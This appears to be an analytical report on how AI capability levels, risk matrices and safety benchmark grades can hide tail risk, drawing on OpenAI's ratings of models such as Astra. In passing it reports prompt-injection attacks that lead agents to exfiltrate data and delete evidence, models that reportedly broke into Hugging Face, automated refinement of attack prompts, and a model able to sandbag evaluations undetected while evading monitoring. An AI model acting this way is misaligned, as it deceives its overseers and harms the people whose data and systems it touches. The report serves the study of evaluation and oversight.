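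CSIS, a think tank in Washington, uses the image of a gate and a ladder to explain why the same model can matter more to some people than to others. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, including money, training, materials and equipment. Each actor starts with some rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. A model that explains a laboratory technique may bring a trained microbiologist to the gate and leave a novice without materials far below it. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be. OpenAI's sentence loosely specifies an actor, but not which rungs the actor already has.

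Fixing the baseline at 2021 changes which models cross the threshold. In an invented example, 2% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and with four successive models the share rises to 5%, 9%, 13% and 17%. If a "meaningful" increase is ten percentage points over the baseline, the threshold is first crossed by the third model. If testers instead compared each model with the one before, no model would add more than four points, so none would cross, even though novices had become more than eight times as likely to succeed. Testers who use a moving baseline can therefore miss a danger that builds up in small steps. But a fixed baseline is becoming harder to test against, because researchers would have to give a control group the internet without the AI tools now built into it.

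OpenAI's routine biology tests do not measure novices directly. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used sets of questions about laboratory work and compared the answers with those of experts. On one set, about finding errors in published protocols, every model scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On another, about virology, every model beat the median expert. On a third, OpenAI used a preset score of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts. When deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, the company counts refusals as correct answers so that they do not make the model appear less capable than it is. These tests can show that a model has knowledge a novice would need, but someone then has to guess how many novices could use it.

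A numerical definition would be easy to write but hard to test. It might require that at least 5% of biology graduates, working alone with the model for six months, complete a specified harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, when no more than 1% could do so with 2021 tools. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 1% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 280 people in each group. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. OpenAI's wording is vague partly because researchers can measure so little.

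### What people hear in a verbal scale

People can agree on a phrase without agreeing on its meaning. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, and Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%. This startled the official, who had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed giving such words numerical ranges, with "probable" meaning 75%, give or take about 12 points.

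The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, assigns official probability ranges to its verbal terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The volunteers' answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and varied with their political ideology and views on climate change. When the researchers printed numerical ranges beside the words, readers distinguished the terms better, agreed more with one another and came closer to the official meanings. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and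 colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries.

These findings apply only partly to capability levels. A probability is a single quantity between 0 and 1, and the IPCC had already fixed the ranges, so the researchers could check readers' answers against them. The biology threshold combines at least four quantities (who, how many, how much help and how severe a threat), so readers have more ways to disagree, and OpenAI has no agreed numbers to print beside it. The lay volunteers are also a poor stand-in for the Safety Advisory Group, a small committee that can develop a shared understanding of the words as it rates one model after another. However, Kent's colleagues were also a small group of specialists, and they still disagreed. The experiments apply most directly to people outside the company, who see only the level and its definition.

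### Judges who agree everywhere except at the top

One way to check a verbal scale is to have several judges apply it independently. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) did this in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* with a scale for the harm that AI agents cause when an attacker hides instructions in the emails or files they read. The scale runs from L0 (no harm) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). At L4, an action affects someone other than the user, for example by sending data to an outsider. At L5, it gives another party access to something.

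A computer program assigned each case a reference level from the agent's logs. Three AI models then read plain descriptions of 188 cases, half of them harmless, and rated them without seeing the reference levels or one another's ratings. The three models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Individual models matched the reference level exactly in 86% to 97% of cases.

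All three judges rated every L6 case as L4. Owiredu-Ashley's results contain only three L6 cases, less than 2% of the sample, so a judge could misrate all of them and still match the reference 98% of the time. These three cases made up about half of the most accurate judge's errors.

Three cases are too few to estimate how often judges would make this mistake, and the judges may not be entirely to blame, because they were told to score the single worst outcome the agent caused. In the example of L6, the agent sends data to an outsider and then deletes the record of the email. On the study's list of actions, sending data out is L4 and deleting an email is L3, so a judge who followed the instructions literally would answer L4. Either way, overall agreement was high even though judges failed to recognise the highest level, because so few cases belonged there. Similarly, OpenAI had never applied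 its Critical level to a model before Astra, so years of agreement about lesser models would be little evidence of whether its committee members understand that level in the same way.

### "Cannot rule out"

When tests can show that a model is below a level but not that it has reached it, a developer has to decide how to treat a model that passes them all. As a precaution, OpenAI treats such a model as having crossed the threshold, so anyone who claims the model is safe has to prove it. This makes sense if overlooking a dangerous model would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards.

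But the rule changes what a level means. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, four of which have a dangerous capability (invented figures). Its tests flag all four, along with six of the 16 that lack the capability, and the developer treats all ten as High. A reader who takes High to mean that a model has the capability will be wrong about six of them, but can correctly assume that the ten models not treated as High lack it.

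That reassurance depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities. OpenAI regards a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since attackers may later find better ways to use it. Strictly speaking, a lower bound cannot rule out greater capability. AI Lab Watch made this criticism of the Preparedness Framework and proposed a safety buffer, in which testers estimate how much better elicitation would raise the score, add that to the result, and compare the total with the threshold. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework mentions "appropriate safety margins", but its example of one is the "cannot rule out" rule itself, which applies only after a model has done well on the tests and so doesn't cover a model that scores poorly because of weak elicitation.

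The rule also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer rule anything out. The level then depends on the remaining evidence or carries over from the previous model.

### Astra in August and September

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but published no scores.

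By 1 September, when it rated Astra Critical, OpenAI had considerably more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built a chain of exploits against a well-defended browser that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

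So the evidence changed from strong performance that left the question open to examples of what the definition describes. Applying the definition still required some judgement. It calls for exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", and people may disagree about whether OpenAI's examples, which come from browsers and an operating system, count as "many". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra went on sale, says in plainer language that the model works "without a person guiding each step". That is easier to satisfy than the definition, because it would allow a person to guide some of the steps.

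The phrase "of all severity levels" had already proved hard to apply in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (not Astra) broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models had reached Critical, although OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed with those experts on a plain reading, but noted that OpenAI might require a more severe kind of exploit, such as one that gives deep control over an operating system. The operating system attack in the September evidence comes much closer to that.

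Readers can tell the August and September states apart from OpenAI's full sentences, because "cannot rule out Critical" and "meets the Critical threshold" are different claims. A one-word label would lose that distinction. For example, a spreadsheet with a column for the cyber level would have to list Astra in August as either High, which understates the concern, or Critical, which overstates the evidence.

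A rating can quickly lose its qualification when people repeat it. In February, OpenAI wrote that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the first model to hit "high" in cybersecurity. Her article explained that this meant OpenAI had classified the model as capable enough to potentially facilitate significant cyber harm. A reader could not tell from the word "High" alone that the capability had not been proven.

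### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

People can also be unsure which safeguards a level requires. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required at the High level. These safeguards were meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work during large-scale internal use. The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks since January 2026.

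The disagreement comes from two neighbouring columns of a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the column on risks, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its technical safeguards could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine its control of all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In the column on safeguards, OpenAI requires the protections against misalignment at High and does not mention autonomy. The Midas Project read the requirement literally. OpenAI said it meant the condition in the first column to apply to the second, admitted that its wording was ambiguous, and added a note to the model's system card to explain its intent.

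Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model. OpenAI has some independent support on the wording. When version 2 was new, AI Lab Watch, which was not sympathetic to OpenAI, remarked that the safeguards might apply only if a model also had long-range autonomy, and that the text was unclear.

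OpenAI's case that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy is weaker. The company told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts agreed, but it also acknowledged that it had no robust tests for it. OpenAI thus assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, yet assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen any.

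The two assumptions are hard to reconcile. OpenAI had said it could not rule out the model automating a cyber operation from start to finish, and it gives a cyberattack without human direction as an example of long-range autonomy. In OpenAI's favour, GPT-5.3-Codex had failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, and a model can also be rated High for automating the search for flaws, which requires less independence. OpenAI was also already monitoring the model's internal use, though it conceded that this monitoring worked only after the fact and would not have been an adequate safeguard.

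OpenAI said it had complied with the law, and the California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute resumed in July, when the models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. If he is right about the autonomy, the framework's ambiguity no longer helps OpenAI, because the company's own reading would also require safeguards.

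## How a rating can hide tail risk

OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what a High rating required, but a rating can hide tail risk even when everyone agrees that it is correct. At least five faults in a scale can cause this. Few scales have all of them, and each matters only under certain conditions.

### An open-ended top level

OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training in security work, as Critical, its highest level. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempts without refusing. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the existing flaws in a test of breaking into websites, while Astra found 32%.

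That gap is modest, and a scale with one more level might still have put the two models together. The larger problem will come with later models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, wrote working exploits for 166 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical, wrote 948 with the same testing system. Anyone who followed only the ratings could tell from the higher level that something had changed, but the rating would stay at Critical even if a successor wrote 5,000.

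The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale also gives accidents of very different sizes the same top rating. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level represents events roughly ten times more severe than the level below. Level 7 has no upper limit and covers any release equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. The 1986 Chernobyl accident released about 5.2 million terabecquerels. When Japan's nuclear regulator raised the Fukushima accident to level 7 in April 2011, it estimated a release of 370,000, about a fourteenth as much. Lower on the scale, a fourteenfold difference would be worth a whole level. Later estimates for Fukushima were higher but still well below Chernobyl's.

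The differences within a top category can be much larger than that. An oil company's risk scale might label any loss above $20 million "catastrophic". BP lost about $50 billion from the Macondo blowout, and that loss would share a category with one 2,500 times smaller.

When a level has no upper limit, readers cannot estimate its average from the rating alone. In an invented example, the top level covers every attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If the sizes of these attacks follow a power law, each tenfold increase in size makes an attack rarer by the same factor, 10^α. The rating is the same whatever the value of α, but the average death toll within the level is 1,000 × α/(α − 1) when α is above 1. With α = 2, attacks ten times larger are 100 times rarer, and the average is 2,000 deaths. With α = 1.1, they are about 13 times rarer, and the average is 11,000. At α = 1 or below, only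 the size of the world's population keeps the average finite.

Whoever runs a scale can add levels at the top, but changing the scale can make older and newer ratings hard to compare. The European Union's energy labels for appliances originally ran from A to G. Krisper recounts that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ as technology became more efficient, then rearranged the whole scale back to A to G. Shoppers now need to know when a label was printed to know what its A means.

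An open-ended top level does no harm while every model is well below it, and it matters little to someone who would already take the strongest available measures for any model at that level. OpenAI itself probably loses little by it, because the company judges the adequacy of safeguards separately and can require more for a stronger model without adding a level. It put Astra on general sale but at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. Both models were rated "Critical", so people outside the company can't tell from the ratings why OpenAI treated them differently.

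### Wide bands

A risk matrix is a table that rates hazards by their likelihood and severity. Engineers, companies and governments have used such tables for decades, so researchers know much more about their faults than about the faults of AI capability levels. For example, one cell of a matrix might cover hazards with a yearly probability of 1% to 10% and a death toll of 100 to 1,000. A hazard at the low end of both ranges would get the same rating as one at the high end, although the first causes one expected death a year and the second causes 100.

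A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with a 9% annual probability of killing 900 people causes 81 expected deaths a year. Another, with an 11% annual probability of killing 110 people, causes 12.1. But the second hazard falls into the next higher likelihood band, so it gets the higher rating.

The risk analyst Tony Cox studied these errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Krisper summarizes three conditions Cox proposed for a sensible matrix. Every hazard with the lowest rating should carry less risk than every hazard with the highest. A small change in likelihood or severity should never move a hazard straight from the lowest rating to the highest. Hazards with the same rating should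 carry roughly the same risk.

If likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 100 in three equal bands, only one matrix with three ratings meets these conditions as nearly as a matrix can:

| | Severity 0–33 | Severity 33–66 | Severity 66–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 66–100% | Low | Medium | High |
| Likelihood 33–66% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Likelihood 0–33% | Low | Low | Low |

Under this matrix, a hazard with a 30% likelihood and the maximum severity of 100 is rated Low, with an expected harm of 30. A hazard with a 35% likelihood and a severity of 35 is rated Medium, even though its expected harm is only about 12. The bottom right-hand cell has to be Low because it also contains hazards with almost no chance of happening. The rules meant to make a matrix consistent therefore give unlikely but very severe hazards the same rating as trivial ones. A finer grid does not necessarily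 help. In a five-by-five version that Krisper reproduces, a hazard with maximum severity is still Low up to a likelihood of 40%.

Cox's harshest finding was that a matrix can be worse than useless. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that this can happen when likelihood falls as severity rises, in which case ranking the hazards at random may give better results. Suppose that a matrix splits each axis at 50 and rates a hazard Low if it is below 50 on both, Medium if it is above 50 on one and High if it is above 50 on both. Here are three invented hazards whose likelihood and severity add up to 75:

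| Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| 65% | 10 | 6.5 | Medium |
| 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

For any set of hazards that add up to 75 in this way, every Medium hazard has a lower expected harm than every Low one. The matrix therefore puts all of these pairs in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get about half of them right. Eight to Late notes that such negative correlations between likelihood and severity are quite common. They are also plausible for AI misuse, since online fraud is frequent but does limited damage per case, while an engineered pandemic is unlikely but could kill millions.

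A risk matrix can also overstate the more severe event. Krisper repeats an example that Cox built on an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard counts both leaks as frequent, but it rates the first Medium, because each spill is negligible, and the second High. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second. The ranking might still be defensible, because ten pounds of fuel in one place could do damage that hundreds of tiny spills would not. Whether a matrix has inverted two risks depends on whether expected loss is the right way to compare them.

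Defenders of matrices reply that many of the problems come from bad design and that critics choose poor examples. They also see a matrix as a quick way to organize a discussion, not as a precise ranking. A designer can define each category with numbers and make the bands narrower. Britain's National Risk Register, a government list of major threats, has used five categories of likelihood, each covering probabilities five times higher than the one below. If severity had bands of the same width, the expected harm within a cell would vary by a factor of 25, compared with 100 in the invented example above. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, similarly acknowledge that matrices can lead to perverse public warnings that are hard to verify, and propose a framework for using matrices coherently. Krisper answers that there is little evidence that matrices improve decisions,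 and that the evidence in favor of matrices consists of arguments.

Narrower numerical bands would address much of the criticism, but capability levels do not yet have numerical bands. OpenAI's definition of High in biology, for example, gives no range for the number of novices helped or the severity of the threat.

Wide bands matter less when hazards are far apart in risk. In a matrix that meets Cox's conditions, everything rated High carries more risk than everything rated Low. Similarly, readers can be fairly confident that a model at OpenAI's Critical level is more dangerous in that area than one that has not reached High, but they should be much less confident about which of two High models is more dangerous.

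### Averaging levels

Suppose that a scale has four levels and that each is ten times worse than the one before, with expected harms of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Two invented models have ratings in three areas of risk:

| | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control | Mean level | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 300 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10,020 |

The two models have the same mean level, but Model B's expected harm is about 33 times Model A's. Adding levels on this scale is equivalent to multiplying the harms they represent, so the mean level corresponds to the geometric mean of the harms, which is 100 for both models. Expected harm depends on the ordinary average, which is 100 for Model A and 3,340 for Model B. Model B's two mild ratings offset its severe one in the mean level, but they don't reduce the severe one's harm.

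Krisper's rule against doing any arithmetic with ranks is right when the distance between ranks is unknown, but too strict for a scale whose steps are all tenfold. On such a scale, adding a hazard's likelihood rank to its severity rank is equivalent to multiplying likelihood by severity, which estimates the hazard's expected harm. Adding ranks is the wrong way to combine separate hazards, because it multiplies their harms when the total is their sum.

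Multiplying ranks instead of averaging them can also hide a severe hazard. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers assess what might go wrong with a product by rating each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three numbers. A hypothetical failure that could kill someone might score 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 2 for detection, which gives 40. A nuisance that scores 4 on each gets 64 and appears more urgent. Krisper questions whether a hazard becomes less severe just because people can detect it.

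MLCommons pools different hazards in its AILuminate benchmark, though it does not average level numbers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that the overall grade depends on the share of violating answers across all 12 hazard categories, so a defamatory answer counts as much as one about weapons of mass destruction. In an invented test with 1,000 prompts per category, a model gives 12 violating answers out of 12,000. Its overall rate is 0.1%, which is just good enough for Excellent. If all 12 answers are about weapons, its rate in that category is 1.2%. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, and the weapons grade would not be Excellent, but a reader who sees only the overall grade would miss this.

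OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report a separate level for each area instead of averaging them. The same problem can arise when someone else combines the levels into a single number, for example on a company's list of approved suppliers. Using the highest level would preserve Model B's 4, but a model rated 4 in all three areas would get the same number.

Averaging scores is useful when they are repeated measurements of the same thing. If five graders score one answer and differ only because of random error, their mean is more reliable than any single score. Whether to average a model's test runs depends on why they differ. If one run failed because a server crashed, the failure is weak evidence about the model. If one run in ten succeeds because the model sometimes finds a better plan, an attacker can keep trying until it does, so the best run matters more than the mean.

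### Rates without severity or volume

AILuminate's evaluator labels each answer as violating or not, but doesn't measure how severe a violation is. A model that gives violating answers to 0.05% of prompts is rated Excellent. If people send it 10 million similar prompts, it will give about 5,000 violating answers.

Suppose that each of these answers does one unit of harm, for a total of 5,000. If five of them were each 100,000 times worse, perhaps because they help someone carry out an attack, the total would be 4,995 + 500,000, or about 505,000 units. The harm would be about 101 times as large, but the rate and the grade would be the same. Ghosh and colleagues list replacing the yes-or-no classification with a gradient as a possible improvement to future versions.

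Those five answers make up one in every 2 million, so a test of 12,000 prompts would have about a 0.6% chance of producing even one. If a model gives no violating answers to 12,000 prompts, its true rate of violating answers could still be as high as 0.025% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 2,500 in 10 million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such rare failures from a small test. The researchers measured the probability that a prompt would lead to a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They called this the prompt's elicitation probability. One way to measure it is to give the model the same prompt many times, since its answers vary. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. They also studied how the highest elicitation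 probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt, the method assumes that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in a million attempts (10^−6) and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, or one success in roughly 460 attempts, and about −1.78 for the worst of 100,000, or one in 60. A test with no harmful answers could therefore still indicate a risk at a larger scale.

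To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of prompts asking for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving misuse. That is still a wide margin, and the average error in the forecast for the worst prompt, across all sample sizes and models, was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the worst ones.

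The method also assumes that the prompts people send after release resemble those in the test, but attackers have good reason to send different ones. In preliminary work for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval found that it could raise the success rate of an attack prompt from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated refinement. Ghosh and colleagues therefore warn that an expert attacker who adapts to a particular model would get violating answers at a far higher rate than AILuminate measures.

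A failure rate can be enough when failures are similar in severity and the reader knows how many prompts to expect. If a company's internal chatbot gets 2,000 questions a month and fails on 0.05% of them, the company can expect about one bad answer a month. If the worst of these would only be embarrassing, the company needs little other information. For a widely used model whose worst answers could contribute to mass harm, the reader also needs to know how much the failures vary in severity and how many prompts to expect.

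### Dropped uncertainty

A rating usually includes no margin of error, which makes uncertain results hard to rate. In a laboratory trial with novices, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models produced a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability under their statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success rate. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some improvement at 85.5%.

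A developer might rate uplift below 1.2 as Low, from 1.2 to 2 as Moderate and above 2 as High (these levels are invented). The estimate of 1.42 would then be Moderate. But if the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 55% chance that the true value is Moderate, with about a 32% chance that it is Low and a 13% chance that it is High. The rating omits that 13%, which someone worried about mass harm would particularly want to know.

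A test of statistical significance can lose information in the same way, because it sorts results into two categories. In the trial's cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference was not significant, with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). Neither result is decisive. Leaving out people who attended less often can bias the comparison, and one of several tasks may reach significance by chance. Still, "no significant uplift" and "significant uplift" sound like opposite findings, although both come from much the same data and the differences were similar in size (13.5 and 17.2 percentage points).

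The interval also applies only to the models of mid-2025 and to participants who were mostly undergraduates. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the molecular cloning task. A newer model might not make those mistakes, and the interval doesn't account for that possibility. A developer that published the full range from 0.74 to 2.62 would still need to say which models it described.

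AILuminate's grades also have a margin of error. Ghosh and colleagues think its largest source is the group of AI models that judges the answers, and that the resulting range for one system can span several grades. The judges are more likely to call a safe answer a violation than to miss a real one. This bias also affects the reference system, so it partly cancels out for most grades, but not for Excellent, which has a fixed cut-off. A model may therefore miss that grade because of the judges' mistakes, though this at least errs on the side of caution.

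Capability tests tend to underestimate a model, because a result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They placed all dangers on one scale of severity, spread tests along it, and estimated the AI system's danger as the most severe danger that any test detected. They assumed that tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

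The chance of missing a danger depends on how thoroughly testing covers the severities between a threshold and the system's true level. If r(y) is the sensitivity of testing at severity y, the probability that no test detects anything above a threshold y* is exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from y* to the true level. Doubling the sensitivity squares this probability, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.09, for example.

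Bova and colleagues illustrated this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold for unacceptable danger at 5. If testing is fairly weak, with a sensitivity of about 0.5 across the scale, a system that reaches 10 has just under a 10% chance of going undetected. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above severity 6 because testers lack the resources to design harder tests, that chance rises to about 40% (the exponent is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and e^−0.9 is 0.41). If the threshold itself is well inside the range where sensitivity is low, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%.

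These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests in this way. Real dangers also do not fit neatly on one scale, and real tests can give false alarms. But the part of the calculation that matters most for tail risk does not depend on the exact figures. Tests for the most severe dangers are the hardest to build, so testing is likely to be least thorough where a mistake would do the most harm. A model rated below the top level would get the same rating whether it had failed many demanding tests or never been given any.

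A model could also fail tests on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI deliberately pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not mean that Astra sandbagged in the tests behind its rating, and hidden ability would not have changed that rating because OpenAI gave it the highest level. The same skill would make a rating much less reliable for a model that tests just below a capability threshold.

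Leaving out the margin of error is harmless when the whole range of plausible values falls within one level. A developer can also account for uncertainty by basing the rating on the upper end of the range, as OpenAI in effect does with its "cannot rule out" rule. Thorough testing just above the threshold also helps. In the example from Bova and colleagues where testing thins out above 6, a programme with four times the sensitivity below that point would miss the dangerous system about 9% of the time, instead of 41%.

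## What decision-makers lose when results are compressed

A missing test result matters to a reader only if it could have changed what they did. For simple decisions, one can calculate how much the reader loses without the result.

### A choice about safeguards

In an invented example, a company wants to offer its customers two AI models, both rated High. One has a 0.2% chance each year of enabling an incident, and the other has an 8% chance. An incident would cost the company $1 billion. Extra safeguards cost $20 million a year for each model and remove 90% of the risk. They are worth buying if the expected loss they prevent (0.9 × $1 billion × the yearly probability of an incident) is more than $20 million, so the company's cut point is a yearly probability of about 2.2%.

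If the company knows both probabilities, it adds no safeguards to the first model, which has an expected loss of 2. It adds safeguards to the second, which brings that model's expected loss to 28, with 20 from the safeguards and 8 from the remaining risk. The average is 15 per model. If the company knows only that both models are High, and that a High model is equally likely to be of either kind, its best estimate of each model's probability is 4.1%. That is above the cut point, so it adds safeguards to both, and the average expected loss is 24.1. Not knowing the probabilities therefore raises its average expected loss by 9.1 per model, entirely because it adds safeguards that the first model did not need.

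If safeguards cost 50 instead, the cut point rises to 5.6%. A company that knows only the level now protects neither model and loses 41 on average. If it knew the probabilities, it would protect the 8% model and lose 30 on average. This mistake is more dangerous than the earlier one because it leaves the 8% model unprotected. Over ten years, that model has a 57% chance of enabling at least one incident without safeguards and an 8% chance with them.

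| Yearly cost of safeguards | Cut point | Average loss with the level alone | Average loss with the probabilities | Cost of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 24.1 | 15 | 9.1 |
| 37 | 4.1% | 41 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 5.6% | 41 | 30 | 11 |
| 80 | 8.9% | 41 | 41 | 0 |

When safeguards are very cheap, the company should protect both models, and when they are very expensive it should protect neither, so the level is enough to decide in both cases. The company loses most when its cut point is close to 4.1%, the band's average, because the level then gives it almost no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

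Suppose instead that dangerous models are rare. Only one High model in 50 has the 8% chance, the rest have 0.2%, and safeguards again cost 20. The average probability is now 0.36%, far below the cut point, so a company that knows only the level protects none of them. It loses an average of 3.6 per model, compared with 2.5 if it knew the probabilities. This difference of about 1 per model comes entirely from the one dangerous model in 50, for which safeguards would have prevented 3.6 times as much loss as they cost. The company could protect every High model to be safe, but it would then lose an average of 20.4 per model, eight times as much as if it knew the probabilities.

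### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision anyone might face. He called each source an experiment. A capability test is an experiment in this sense because its score depends partly on how dangerous the model is, which is unknown.

Let s be the unknown state, x the score and g(x) the level that the developer assigns to that score. Let u(a, s) be a user's benefit from taking action a when the state is s. A rational user looks at the information, works out the expected benefit of each action and picks the best. The average benefit is then:

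- with the score, E[max over a of E(u(a, s) | x)]
- with the level, E[max over a of E(u(a, s) | g(x))]

A score is always worth at least as much to a decision-maker as the level it is converted to, because someone who has the score can work out the level and make the same choice as someone who has only the level. Knowing the level isn't enough to work out the score, since many scores lead to the same level.

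The two values are equal exactly when, in every band, a single action is best for all the scores that can occur there. A user who has only the level must choose one action for the whole band, and loses something on average if a different action would be better for some of those scores.

Blackwell's result also covers cases where one signal is turned into another partly by chance. The second signal is then called a garbling of the first. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes a numerical example that can serve as an invented capability test. A safe model gets a low score 60% of the time, a middle score 30% and a high score 10%. A dangerous model gets these scores 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, a model with a high score has an 86% chance of being dangerous, and a model with a middle score has a 50% chance.

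Now suppose the developer gives middle and high scores the same level. A reader who sees that level can conclude only that the model has a 69% chance of being dangerous. In symbols, a table μ gives the probability of each score in each state, and a table Q gives the probability of each level for each score. Multiplying them gives ν = μQ, the probability of each level in each state. QuantEcon explains that a garbling like this can only move beliefs back towards their starting point, which was 50% in this example.

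In 1951 Blackwell proved that a garbling is never better for any user than the source it was made from. For problems with two possible states, he also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every user and every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to experiments with a finite number of outcomes, then removes that restriction. The converse implies that many sources can't be ranked overall. A score on a virology test and a memo by three virologists are not garblings of each other, so each will be more useful for some decisions.

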